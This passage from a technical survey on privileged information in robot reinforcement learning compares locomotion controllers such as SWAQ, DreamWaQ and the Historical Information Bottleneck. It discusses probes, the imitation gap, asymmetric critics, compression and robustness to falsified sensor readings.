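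An error in $\tilde v_t$ becomes an error in the policy's input. Suppose a robot commanded to move at 0.5 metres per second trips and slows to 0.2, but the estimate is still 0.6. The policy then slows the robot further when it should be recovering speed, and the error can feed back into the next estimate, as in Mehta and colleagues' load-carrying robot. Nahrendra and colleagues found that an estimator without the terrain latent became inaccurate when the robot stumbled on stairs, and they warn that such errors can cause catastrophic failure.

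Their remedy is to let the policy train on the estimator's output some of the time. The probability of doing so is

$$p = 1 - \tanh(\sigma_R / \mu_R),$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward across many randomized simulations. Early in training, rewards vary widely and the policy seldom has to cope with a poor estimate. If $\sigma_R$ equals $\mu_R$, then $p$ is about 24%. If it falls to a fifth of $\mu_R$, $p$ rises to about 80%.

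Nahrendra and colleagues pushed simulated robots in random directions once a second until they fell. With the adaptive schedule, the robot withstood pushes of up to 1.12 metres per second on average, compared with 1.02 without it, though this difference is smaller than the spread in either result. In a separate 30-minute random walk, the schedule increased the share of time survived from 90.7% to 95.2%. A two-stage controller in the style of Rapid Motor Adaptation withstood pushes of up to 0.71 metres per second on average and survived 82.4% of the time. The disturbances were random, and the researchers did not search for harmful commands. Most falls followed a sharp change of command, which suggests that an adversary able to choose commands could do more harm.

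SWAQ has no separate velocity estimate for the policy to depend on, and it doesn't require information to be passed to the policy in a form chosen by the designers. Errors can still reach the actions, because the policy head's only input is the latent, and a latent that misrepresents the stairs can produce a bad step.

### Harder terrain with fewer operations

Pan and colleagues trained SWAQ alongside a version of DreamWaQ and three other controllers, using the same simulated humanoid, reward and curriculum. The terrain level in the table is a difficulty score that rises as the robots progress to harder ground.

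| Controller | Peak mean terrain level | Mean forward-speed error | Operations per control step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent policy with a height map | 5.89 | 0.557 | 0.534 million |
| SWAQ | 5.54 | 0.567 | 0.479 million |
| DreamWaQ | 4.82 | 0.485 | 0.861 million |
| Transformer with 16 steps of history | 4.49 | 0.581 | 6.583 million |
| Policy without memory | 4.15 | 0.587 | 0.113 million |

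SWAQ reached a peak terrain level 15.0% higher than DreamWaQ's and needed 44.4% fewer operations per step. It came fairly close to the policy that received a terrain map. DreamWaQ followed the commanded speed more accurately, but its robots were on easier terrain, which may explain some of that advantage. The table gives one value per controller and doesn't report the variation between training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to chance.

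SWAQ and DreamWaQ differ in more than whether the policy receives an explicit estimate. SWAQ has a recurrent memory, while this version of DreamWaQ takes a fixed window of ten past readings. SWAQ's encoder is also trained to predict ground heights, and DreamWaQ's is not. The 15.0% could come from any of these differences.

The ablations are more informative about privileged information. Pan and colleagues kept the same recurrent actor and training settings but removed the terrain targets, the robot-state targets or both. Removing both lowered return, terrain progress and speed tracking the most. Removing either set alone lowered them less, perhaps because joint movements also reflect the terrain. This is good evidence that the reconstruction loss improves nominal performance. However, none of the ablations removes all privileged information, because SWAQ's asymmetric critic also uses simulator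 data. The robot-state targets also include the next sensor readings, so some of the benefit may come from learning to predict the robot's own movement.

It is still unclear how much of the benefit depends on privileged targets. *SLR*, a method for training four-legged robots without privileged information, outperformed the reference results from four open-source code repositories. This shows that privileged information isn't always necessary for a strong controller. However, the comparisons kept each repository's own settings, so they don't show what privileged information would have added to SLR.

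On hardware, SWAQ's humanoid went up and down a staircase of six 10 cm steps, and a four-legged Go1 did the same on three 13 cm steps. Both robots had to hit the first step before lifting a foot onto it. Pan and colleagues show individual trials and give no success rate.

### What a linear probe can detect

The ablations don't show what information reaches the actions. For that, Pan and colleagues used linear probes, a tool that *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. The researcher freezes the network, records the activity $h$ of one layer and fits a weighted sum, $\hat y = w^\top h + b$, to a quantity such as the slope of the ground. A test on fresh data then gives

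$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average, $\bar y$.

At the last layer before SWAQ's action, probes predicted body velocity with an $R^2$ of 0.76, the slope ahead with 0.66 and the ground heights with 0.54. The policy head gets no direct gradient from the reconstruction loss, so this information persisted through two layers trained only to produce actions. Probes predicted the decoder's estimates better, with an $R^2$ of 0.93 for slope and 0.92 for heights. The layer's activity therefore matched the network's estimate of the terrain more closely than the terrain itself, and would reflect the mistakes in that estimate.

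A high score shows that a weighted sum can extract the quantity from the layer, but this might be possible without the reconstruction loss. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that probes can extract significant information even from networks with random weights. The natural control would be to probe the ablated controller, trained without the reconstruction loss, but the published probes cover only the full method.

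A low score is also ambiguous. If a latent contains two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the ground is slippery whenever they match, then no weighted sum of the two can predict friction. A policy could still determine friction by multiplying them. More generally, a failed linear probe doesn't establish that information is absent (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

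As with the friction reconstructed from ANYmal's controller, even a perfect score doesn't show whether the policy uses the information. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, tested this on $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that converts camera images and written instructions into robot actions. A linear probe recovered how much of a task remained with an $R^2$ of 0.95. When they changed the instruction from moving a pear to moving an apple, the probe's output barely changed, which suggests that it relied on the images alone. They then shifted the model's internal activity along the probe's direction, as though the task were 20% further along. The shift did not change the progress readings from later layers or make the actions resemble those from later in the task. They tested one direction at one layer, so the model may use progress information in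 some other form.

The same gap can appear even when the information is clearly relevant. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), probes identified the object named in the instruction almost perfectly, but the robot policies sometimes chose the wrong object. Pan and colleagues do not report an equivalent test of SWAQ, which would shift the latent towards a steeper slope and check whether the robot lifts its feet higher.

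### From recovering a variable to earning the same return

The paper's theory concerns how much return a controller could lose by using its latent in place of the true privileged variable $y$. Let $J^*_o$ be the highest expected return any policy can achieve from the current reading $o$. Let $J^*_{o,y}$ be the highest when the policy also receives $y$, and $J^*_{o,h}$ the highest when it receives the previous step's latent $h$ in place of $y$.

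**Extra information can't lower the best achievable return.** A policy that receives $y$ can ignore it and act on $o$ alone, so $J^*_{o,y} \ge J^*_o$. The inequality doesn't guarantee that training will find the better policy.

**Exact recovery makes the latent a full substitute.** Suppose some function $g$ recovers the variable without error, $y = g(h)$. For any privileged policy $\pi^+(a \mid o, y)$, we can build

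$$\tilde\pi(a \mid o, h) = \pi^+(a \mid o, g(h)).$$

The policy $\tilde\pi$ takes the same actions with the same probabilities in every situation, so it earns the same return, and $J^*_{o,h} \ge J^*_{o,y}$. This requires a policy network flexible enough to represent $\tilde\pi$. It also requires that the hidden quantities can be recovered exactly from every possible history, which is not the case when a blind robot approaches its first stair.

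**Approximate recovery leaves a bounded gap.** If the decoder's mean squared error on the training distribution is at most $\varepsilon$, in the scaled units of the loss, then

$$|J(\pi^+) - J(\tilde\pi)| \le \frac{2 r_{\max} L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{C\varepsilon}.$$

The bound relies on the policy network being able to represent $\tilde\pi$, as before, and on three further assumptions:

- The reward at each step lies between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$.
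- The privileged policy is smooth. When $y$ changes by one scaled unit, the probability of any set of actions changes by at most $L$.
- The training data cover the situations that the privileged policy visits. No combination of reading, latent and privileged variable is more than $C$ times as likely under that policy as in the data.

The proof bounds how much the decoder's error can reduce the return. If the squared error is $\varepsilon$ in training, it is at most $C\varepsilon$ in the situations the privileged policy visits, so the average error there is at most $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$. Smoothness limits the resulting difference in action probabilities to $L\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$. The remaining factor converts that difference into lost immediate and future reward.

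The constant is large, as in the bound on adversarial loss by Zhang and colleagues. With $r_{\max} = L = C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ gives a maximum gap of 2,000, although any two policies can differ by at most 200. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 would require an error of no more than 0.00000025. Smoothness is also doubtful at a stair edge, where a difference of a centimetre can change whether the foot should land or lift, and this is where SWAQ's reconstruction was poor. The theorem supports the idea that better recovery permits a better policy, but it doesn't explain the measured 15.0%.

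### Matching moments and removing a scaffold

Other single-stage methods train the latent without requiring it to reproduce each hidden quantity. In *Contrastive Representation Learning for Robust Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Humanoid Locomotion*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the actor's latent to match a privileged description of the same moment. The loss compares the latent with descriptions from many moments and falls when the latent is most similar to the one from its own moment. The encoder therefore has to retain information that distinguishes one moment's terrain and body state from another's, which needn't include every ground height. It could also retain details that identify a moment but don't help the robot walk.

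Lu and colleagues report that their full method had a success rate of about 85% on simulated 30 cm stairs. Removing the contrastive loss lowered success on the higher stairs. DreamWaQ's success rate fell below 60% in the hardest conditions, but the full method also differs from DreamWaQ by adjusting the timing of the robot's gait, so only the ablation isolates the effect of the contrastive loss.

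*VPIES* (2026) first gives the policy a variational latent computed from privileged data. As training proceeds, an increasing penalty pulls the latent's distribution towards one that is the same in every situation, gradually removing its information about the terrain. The policy comes to rely on an encoder of past sensor readings instead. In simulation outside the training conditions, VPIES reports about 20% better robustness than strong baselines.

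### Accurate recovery with false readings

Pan, Nahrendra, Lu and their colleagues did not test their methods against an adversary. SWAQ's training includes sensor noise, random forces and sudden changes in body velocity, and Lu and colleagues also trained with random pushes. The VPIES abstract mentions no adversarial test. These methods may be robust to attack, but their results don't measure this.

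Low reconstruction error doesn't show that an encoder is robust either, because the error is averaged over unperturbed readings. Suppose two sensors both report a hidden quantity $y$ exactly, so that $x_1 = x_2 = y$. One encoder computes $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ and another computes $10x_1 - 9x_2$. Both recover $y$ perfectly, and a linear probe would give both a score of 1. If an adversary changes each reading by up to 0.1, the first encoder's error can't exceed 0.1, but the second's can reach 1.9.

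Training with random noise would favour the first encoder, since independent errors partly cancel in an average. With 100 sensors and a typical random error of 0.1 in each, the average is off by only about 0.01. But if an adversary shifts all 100 readings by 0.1 in the same direction, the errors don't cancel and the average moves by the full 0.1.

The return bound doesn't help here because its coverage assumption can fail. False readings can create combinations of $o$, $h$ and $y$ that never occur in untampered data, such as a latent that indicates a staircase while the robot stands on flat ground. No finite $C$ covers a combination with zero probability in training. Pan and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they fed the decoder's predictions back to the actor as if they were sensor readings and simulated one second of movement. The movement stayed plausible when the simulation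 started during steady climbing. When it started just after the first collision with a stair, small errors accumulated until the predicted robot was badly off balance.

A false reading drops out of the input to DreamWaQ's estimator after about a tenth of a second, although the robot may already have taken a bad step by then. SWAQ's recurrent memory has no fixed cutoff, which lets it retain evidence of a stair after the collision but could also let it retain false evidence of a stair.

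## When imitating a better-informed expert lowers performance

Suppose a robot has two buttons, and a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines which of them earns 1 point and which loses 1. Before pressing a button, the robot can look, which reveals the bit but loses 0.1 points.

An expert that receives the bit as privileged information presses the correct button at once and earns 1. It never looks, because looking would only lower its reward by 0.1. Its student has the same blank input at the start of every run, and the expert's recorded actions are split evenly between the two buttons, so the student learns to press each button half the time and averages 0. The best policy without privileged information looks first, presses the correct button and earns 0.9. Of the 1 point that the student loses relative to the expert, 0.1 comes from the missing information and 0.9 comes from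 copying an expert that had no reason to look.

DAgger wouldn't help, because the expert would never label a state with "look". Plain reinforcement learning can find the better policy because it compares returns, and runs that start with "look" can earn 0.9.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, named this problem. They prove that a perfectly trained student learns

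$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) \,\big|\, o\big],$$

which is the teacher's action probabilities averaged over all the states that could have produced the observation $o$.

A student that averages over a better-informed expert's actions can end up with a negative average reward. In the Poisoned Doors example, one of four doors gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a fixed code, which the agent has to find by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their order changes from run to run. The expert knows which door gives 2 and opens it. The student doesn't know, so it picks one of the three at random and averages −0.67. Starting reinforcement learning from this student is worse than starting from an untrained network, because the student must first unlearn its preference for those three doors and then find the code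 by chance.

### Knowing the state and knowing enough to act

A robot's sensor readings usually reveal most of the state and are only sometimes ambiguous. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, where copying an expert (distillation) and direct reinforcement learning are both plausible choices.

Their theoretical model is the perturbed Block MDP. In an ordinary Block MDP, each observation can come from only one state, so a single observation identifies the state. In the perturbed version, this holds with probability $1-\delta$ at each step. Otherwise the observation can be anything, including one that points to the wrong state.

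The robot's belief $b_h$ is the probability of each possible state at step $h$, given everything it has observed and done. Song and colleagues define two errors in terms of this belief:

$$\varepsilon^{\text{decode}}_h = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \max_s b_h(s)\big], \qquad \varepsilon^{\text{contract}}_h = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert b_h - b_h^{L} \rVert_1 .$$

The decodability error is the average probability that the robot's best guess of the state is wrong. A problem is approximately decodable when this error is small. The belief contraction error uses $b_h^L$, the belief that the robot would form from only its last $L$ observations and actions. Under belief contraction, this error shrinks as $L$ grows, so older history has little effect on the belief.

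The expert's action depends on the true state, so distillation needs approximate decodability, meaning that recent sensor readings nearly determine that state. Reinforcement learning with a short memory needs belief contraction, meaning that older readings would add little information about the state, even if recent ones leave it uncertain.

Suppose a robot walks on ground that is either firm or icy, and its sensor identifies the surface correctly 90% of the time. The robot earns 1 point per step for striding on firm ground or crawling on ice, and loses 5 for striding on ice or crawling on firm ground. Shuffling earns 0.8 on either surface. The expert is given the true surface, so it never shuffles.

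- If the surface stays the same throughout a run, the student can pool its readings. A majority of five readings is wrong only 0.9% of the time, and copying the expert then earns about 0.95 per step.
- If the surface changes at random at every step, old readings are worthless. A student that takes the expert's most likely action is wrong 10% of the time and earns 0.4. Reinforcement learning can discover shuffling, which earns 0.8, from the latest reading alone.

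The theorems follow the same pattern. When the dynamics are deterministic, an ideal student that uses its whole history loses an amount proportional to $\delta$, regardless of the run's length. For random dynamics, Song and colleagues construct a case in which no deployable policy can reproduce the expert's behaviour, however long its memory. In that case, the mismatch grows with $\delta$ times the length of the run until it reaches a ceiling.

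Belief contraction doesn't depend on whether the dynamics are random. For $S$ possible states and $\delta$ below 1/8, its error is at most $2\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}$. With $\delta = 0.01$, adding one step to the memory length $L$ divides this bound by about 3.5. However, the running time of the reinforcement learning algorithm in the guarantee grows exponentially with $L$. That algorithm is for small discrete problems, so the theory is only a rough guide to deep networks.

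Privileged information has a provable advantage when the history identifies the state exactly. Song and colleagues cite a result from *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) that the number of samples needed to learn with the state then grows only polynomially. Without the state, the number can grow as $A^L$ in the worst case, where $A$ is the number of actions and $L$ is the number of steps of memory. With ten actions and five steps, $A^L$ is 100,000.

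### Copying against direct learning in simulation

The experiments use three simulated tasks: a two-legged walker running, a dog walking and a humanoid walking. The expert receives the simulator's state. The deployable policies receive the last three camera images, unless an experiment varies the number. Images show positions much better than speeds. When Song and colleagues trained a network to predict the state from images, its normalised squared error was 0.006 for the angle of the left elbow and 0.82 for the angular velocity of the left ankle. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

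The experiments compared three ways to train the image policy: behaviour cloning (copying recorded runs of the expert), DAgger, and reinforcement learning without privileged information. The reinforcement learning used the same algorithm that had trained the expert. Each experiment was repeated five times.

With deterministic physics, DAgger performed best on all three tasks. It learned faster than reinforcement learning in wall-clock time, even counting the expert's training time. Behaviour cloning was competitive on the walker but fell behind on the dog and the humanoid. When Song and colleagues lengthened the runs from 50 to 450 steps, behaviour cloning's losses grew more than DAgger's.

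They made the dynamics random by adding Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, to every motor command in the humanoid and dog tasks. Reinforcement learning generally did better relative to DAgger as the noise increased, and it outperformed DAgger at the higher levels. A longer memory, up to four images, didn't help DAgger. It sometimes helped reinforcement learning but made training take longer.

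All the experiments ran on a single L40S graphics card. Reinforcement learning used 50,000 simulated episodes, whereas behaviour cloning used 2,000 recorded ones. Song and colleagues plot return against time, which shows the trade-off more clearly than a total would. Behaviour cloning was faster and produced a better policy when the physics was deterministic, but with enough motor noise, reinforcement learning ended with the better policy despite being slower.

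At each noise level, the policies had the same task and the same kind of input, so the comparison of the two training methods is fair. But as in the ANYmal comparison, the student's advantage may come from its target actions as well as from privileged information.

The theory also only partly explains the results. The estimated belief contraction error was highest for the dog task, yet reinforcement learning came closest to the best return on that task. Song and colleagues also did not study tasks in which the robot must act to gain information, so DAgger's good results don't apply to the hidden bit.

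### A better expert to copy

The best expert for the task was not always the best one to copy. Song and colleagues trained experts under five levels of motor noise, from 0.1 to 0.5, and distilled each into a student in an environment with noise of 0.2. Although the expert trained at 0.2 matched that environment exactly, students of some experts trained with more noise earned more reward. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog. It disappeared in an environment without motor noise, where the expert trained without noise was the best to copy.

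Their explanation is that noise makes the expert's actions vary less between similar states. Suppose any joint angle from 10 to 20 degrees works in one state, and any angle from 12 to 22 works in a similar one. Without noise, the expert has no reason to prefer the middle of either range, so it may choose 10 in the first state and 22 in the second. Each of those angles fails in the other state. If noise can shift its angle by up to 4 degrees, the expert has to aim for 14 to 16 in the first state and 16 to 18 in the second. All of these angles work in both states, so a student that can't tell the states apart can still copy the expert successfully.

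The noisier experts whose students performed better also took actions that were easier to predict from images, which supports this account. But too much noise may leave no safe angle. Song and colleagues call these results largely a proof of concept.

### Searching the expert's data for conflicts

Engineers can look for the problem before they train a student. The expert of Niu and colleagues computes its action as

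$$u = 100\left(\frac{10e - d}{a} - x\right),$$

where $e$ is the tracking error, $x$ is a measured state, and the gain $a$ and disturbance $d$ are privileged. With $e = 0.1$, $x = 0$ and $a = 0.5$, the action is 200 if $d = 0$ and −200 if $d = 2$. A student whose only inputs are $e$ and $x$ would have to produce both actions from the same numbers.

Exact repeats like this are rare in continuous data, so their state-action conflict test looks for near-repeats. It puts the measurements on a common scale, finds neighbouring observations from different hidden conditions and collects the pairs

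$$\mathcal{C} = \{(i,j) : \lVert o_i - o_j \rVert \le \epsilon,\ |u_i - u_j| > \tau\}.$$

The engineer chooses the thresholds for similar observations ($\epsilon$) and different actions ($\tau$). If there are many conflicts, a single observation can't determine what the expert does.

A conflict doesn't always lower performance, because two different actions may both work, as with the joint angles. A student can also fail for other reasons. Adding a history lowered the normalised action error of Niu and colleagues' direct-imitation network from 0.396 to 0.345, but the network still failed all four control trials.

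### Limiting what the teacher receives

A teacher's actions can't depend on information it never receives. Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026), in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, apply this idea to the four-legged ANYmal-D and the two-legged TRON1. They give the critic contact states from the simulator, which indicate which parts of the robot's body are touching something. They withhold these states from the teacher's policy because the teacher learned to walk robustly without them, and because a larger difference in information between teacher and student can make the student harder to train.

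The teacher still receives an exact terrain map and the body's velocity, so its information differs from the student's. The main ablations test other parts of the design and don't show how much withholding contact data from the teacher helped. Contact data did improve the performance of Nam and colleagues' two-legged wheeled robot, whose history encoder learned to estimate the teacher's contact latent. Whether to give the teacher contact data therefore depends on how much of it the student can recover.

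Two other methods automate that decision. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) and *RAIL* (2026) both train a shared representation of the teacher's and student's observations, and the teacher acts on the information common to both. In the hidden-bit task, such a teacher wouldn't have the bit at the start, so it would have to learn to look. Its student could then copy that behavior and earn 0.9.

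Restricting the teacher makes its task harder. A teacher with full information learns faster and performs better, which is much of the reason for using one, and a restricted teacher loses some of that advantage. The evidence for the alignment method comes from two environments that its designers built to expose the imitation gap, so it may help less where the gap is small.

### Reinforcement learning for the student

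The alternative is to keep the well-informed teacher and let the student learn from reward where copying fails. The method of Weihs and colleagues, ADVISOR, sets the balance separately for each situation:

$$L = w(s)\,L_{\text{imitation}} + \big(1 - w(s)\big)\,L_{\text{RL}}.$$

ADVISOR trains an auxiliary network to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations. When the prediction is accurate, $w$ is close to 1 and the student copies the teacher; otherwise, $w$ is close to 0 and the student learns from reward. In the hidden-bit task, the network would predict poorly until the student had looked at the bit, so the student could learn to look from reward and then copy the teacher's choice of button. Across 13 simulated tasks, ADVISOR outperformed imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone and fixed combinations of the two.

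Zhang, Klemm and colleagues train their walking student on reward, the teacher's actions and the teacher's map embedding. They turn off the main reinforcement learning term for the first 5,000 of 40,000 iterations. In simulation, a student trained without reinforcement learning did well on the training terrains but generalised poorly to new ones, and a student trained without a teacher struggled to learn within the same training budget. These ablations are good evidence that reward and teacher supervision complement each other in normal performance, though they don't isolate the effect of privileged information either.

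Training the ANYmal-D policies would take a single RTX 4090 graphics card about 60 days, so the researchers split the work across eight cards. The TRON1 policies would take one card about 30 days. *RAIL* criticises repairs of this kind because they bring back the heavy computation of reinforcement learning that distillation was meant to avoid.

### Why a critic benefits from the state

With a privileged critic, the actor learns from reward instead of copying an expert. In the hidden-bit task, the critic could receive the bit during training, and the actor could still learn to look for the bit because it was trained on its own reward.

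The critic would need the history too. Looking doesn't change the bit, so a critic that receives only the bit gives the same estimate $V$ before and after. With $\gamma = 1$, the score $\delta = r + V(s') - V(s)$ for looking is then always −0.1, and training discourages it. If the critic receives both the bit and the history, and the actor guesses unless it has looked, the estimate rises from 0 to 1 after looking, so looking scores $-0.1 + 1 - 0 = 0.9$. This is a small case of the bias that *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* identified in critics that use only the state.

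It is less clear why the state helps at all. The actor has only the history, and the value of a history is the average over the states it could have led to, $V(h) = \mathbb{E}[V(h,s) \mid h]$. In principle, a critic with the history alone could learn everything the actor needs. Baisero (2025), in *Role of State in Partially Observable RL*, proposes four explanations for why the state improves training anyway:

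- The state adds information that the history lacks. This effect should be strongest when the history leaves the state uncertain.
- The state is a convenient summary of information already in the history, such as the robot's position. This should matter most when the history determines the state.
- The critic's estimates vary with the state even when the history is the same, and this variation encourages exploration.
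- The state is easier to learn from than a long history. The critic improves early, which helps the history encoder, then the policy and then the data that the policy collects.

Baisero also proposes tests to distinguish these explanations. One replaces the true state with another drawn at random from the states consistent with the history. The critic's values keep the same mean and variance but no longer reflect what actually happened. If training still improved, the correct state couldn't be the reason. Another test adds plain noise of the same variance to a critic that has only the history.

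The first experiments use HeavenHell, a task in which the agent must visit an oracle to learn which exit is good. They compare a history-only critic with critics that also receive either the full state, the location of the good exit, the agent's position or random noise, over five training runs. Baisero presents the results as preliminary and doesn't choose among the explanations.

For linear critics, *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* attributes the benefit of giving the critic the state to avoiding errors from aliasing. Aliasing occurs when the agent's limited memory represents two histories in the same way even though they imply different beliefs about the state. But *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) notes that asymmetric representation learning still lacks a detailed theoretical justification, so the evidence that privileged information improves the latent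 representation is mostly empirical.

### A loss that needs no attacker

The imitation gap lowers performance even when no one falsifies the readings. The student in the hidden-bit task averages 0 under these conditions because it never learned to get the information it needs. Adversarial fragility causes a further loss when someone does falsify the readings, and a remedy for the imitation gap can increase that loss.

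Suppose an attacker can reverse what the look reveals. The guessing student still averages 0, but the policy that looks loses 0.1 for looking and 1 for pressing the wrong button, for a return of −1.1. Looking therefore has a higher nominal return than guessing but a lower worst-case return. If the attack succeeds with probability $q$, the average return from looking is $0.9 - 2q$, which is better than guessing only when $q$ is below 0.45.

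The student that Niu and colleagues based on an estimate of the gain has a similar weakness. It calculates a rate of change from readings 0.0001 seconds apart, so an error of 0.001 in one reading changes that rate by 10. The student failed a difficult test case with random noise of that size, and an adversary could choose the sign and timing of each error.

Zhang, Klemm and colleagues tested their student with missing and randomly misplaced points in its depth images, at higher levels than in training. Its success rate didn't fall and sometimes rose slightly, perhaps because uncertain areas of the map made it more cautious. But random points are a mild test. An attacker would try to make the map show solid ground where there is none. That error occurred in a separate simulation with a different mapping network, and the robot misstepped and couldn't recover.

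The noisier experts of Song and colleagues might help with both ambiguous and slightly false readings, because a student whose actions change little between similar states is less affected by either. But the experiments measured only return under random motor noise and did not test the students against adversarial attacks.

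## Limiting how much information the representation carries

A reconstruction loss trains the latent to retain privileged quantities such as ground height, but doesn't penalise the latent for retaining anything else. The information bottleneck adds that penalty, training an encoder to keep what predicts a chosen target and discard the rest of the input. If the policy's only input is the latent, a reading that doesn't affect the latent can't affect the robot's actions, even when an adversary falsifies it. Compression might therefore make a controller more robust.

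### The price of a bit

The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $X$, on average. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. A report that is always right about the toss provides the whole bit, and a report that is right 90% of the time provides about 0.53 bits. With input $X$, target $Y$ and latent $Z$, the bottleneck minimises

$$L = -I(Z;Y) + \beta I(Z;X).$$

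Suppose a robot's history contains three independent yes/no facts, each equally likely to be true or false. The first is whether a foot slipped, which always shows whether the ground is icy. The second is whether the body tilted, which shows whether the ground slopes up or down but is right only 90% of the time. The third is whether the left foot moved first, which is irrelevant. The target is the ice and the slope, and the encoder can keep or drop each fact.

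| Facts in the latent | Bits about the target | Bits kept | $L$ at $\beta = 0.1$ | $L$ at $\beta = 0.7$ | $L$ at $\beta = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip, tilt and first foot | 1.53 | 3 | −1.23 | 0.57 | 2.07 |
| Slip and tilt | 1.53 | 2 | **−1.33** | −0.13 | 0.87 |
| Slip | 1 | 1 | −0.90 | **−0.30** | 0.20 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the encoder drops only the irrelevant fact. At 0.7, it also drops the tilt, so the policy has to act without it. At 1.2, it keeps nothing. The encoder keeps nothing for any input once $\beta$ exceeds 1, because the latent can't contain more information about the target than about the input. *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (2026) gives the same result with the weight on the prediction term instead.

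Mutual information is hard to calculate for long sensor histories, so engineers usually minimise an upper bound. The encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each number in the latent, and the policy receives a random draw from that distribution. The penalty measures how far the distribution is from a standard normal. For one number, in bits, it is

$$\frac{\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2}{2 \ln 2}.$$

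If the latent's mean $\mu$ is 1 on ice and −1 on firm ground, a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 gives a penalty of 0.72 bits, and the sign of the latent identifies the ground correctly 84% of the time. Halving $\sigma$ raises the penalty to 1.18 bits and the accuracy to 98%. DreamWaQ's variational latent has this kind of penalty, as does the variational encoder of a drone controller discussed later.

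### Compressing the history into privileged information

He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap from the Information Bottleneck Perspective*, applied this idea to privileged information. In their method, the Historical Information Bottleneck, the input is the history $H_t$ (50 steps of sensor readings and actions) and the target is the privileged state $S^p_t$:

$$\min\ -I(Z_t; S^p_t) + \alpha I(H_t; Z_t).$$

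There is no teacher policy. The history encoder trains in one stage, alongside the policy, on the loss

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{sim}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0.1.$$

- $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss.
- $L_{\text{sim}}$ stands in for the information about the privileged state. Small networks convert the latent and the privileged state into two vectors, and the loss is lowest when the vectors point in the same direction.
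- $L_{\text{KL}}$ is the penalty for distance from a standard normal.

$L_{\text{sim}}$ would also reach its minimum if both vectors were the same constant, which would make the latent useless. To prevent this, the last network on the privileged side changes only as a slow moving average of its counterpart on the history side.

The policy receives both the latent and the current sensor readings. The bottleneck compresses only the information from the history, so a false current reading still reaches the policy directly.

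He and colleagues also prove a bound on the value lost by acting on a prediction of the privileged state. The bound depends on the prediction error and on how much the history leaves uncertain. It has no term for compression, so it supports retaining privileged information but gives no reason to discard the rest.

Their simulated tasks were balancing a pendulum, spinning an object with a finger and walking on four legs. Each run drew new values for quantities such as gravity, friction and motor strength. The tests used the training range and two wider ones. In the walking task, the widest friction range was six times as wide as in training. The baselines were a student in the style of Rapid Motor Adaptation, DreamWaQ, plain domain randomization, and a method called Dropper that gradually removes the privileged inputs. The average returns for four-legged walking were:

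| Controller | Training range | Wider range | Widest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with privileged information | 973 | 946 | 922 |
| Historical Information Bottleneck | 947 | 928 | 905 |
| DreamWaQ | 877 | 820 | 802 |
| Student (Rapid Motor Adaptation) | 864 | 829 | 793 |
| Dropper | 334 | 288 | 286 |
| Domain randomization | 224 | 203 | 165 |

The bottleneck controller lost 4.4% of its return between the training range and the widest range, while DreamWaQ lost 8.6%. On the finger task, the bottleneck controller lost 9.6% and DreamWaQ lost 5.6%, but the bottleneck controller still had the highest return of any controller without privileged inputs. When He and colleagues changed the length of the walker's back legs instead, the Rapid Motor Adaptation student had a slightly higher return than the bottleneck controller in the widest range (817 against 812).

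They also trained a simulated A1 robot to cross rough terrain blind. It succeeded on 96.7% of stair runs, compared with 94.2% for the student and 94.1% for DreamWaQ, and on 85.8% of runs over scattered obstacles, compared with 82.1% and 81.3%. On hardware, it got down from a 0.6-metre ledge in all 10 trials, while DreamWaQ always failed. For another test, in which someone pulled back one of the robot's legs as it ran, the paper reports success rates of 75% and 25% and mentions 10 trials, though neither rate is possible with exactly 10.

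These results don't show what compression contributed, because DreamWaQ also has a compression penalty and the methods differ in other ways. In the ablation that comes closest to testing this, He and colleagues trained the history encoder on reward alone, and the controller almost failed at four-legged walking. But this ablation removed $L_{\text{sim}}$ and $L_{\text{KL}}$ together. It is good evidence that the combined loss improves nominal performance, but most of the benefit could come from the privileged target. Training with $L_{\text{sim}}$ but without $L_{\text{KL}}$ would isolate the effect of compression.

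The changed conditions were random draws, and He and colleagues did not test the controllers against an adversary.

### Predicting the next latent

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, did test compressed policies against an adversary. The policy in their method acts on a latent $z_t$ that an encoder $\phi$ computes from the current observation $s_t$. A third network, $m$, predicts the next latent from the present latent and action. The reward becomes

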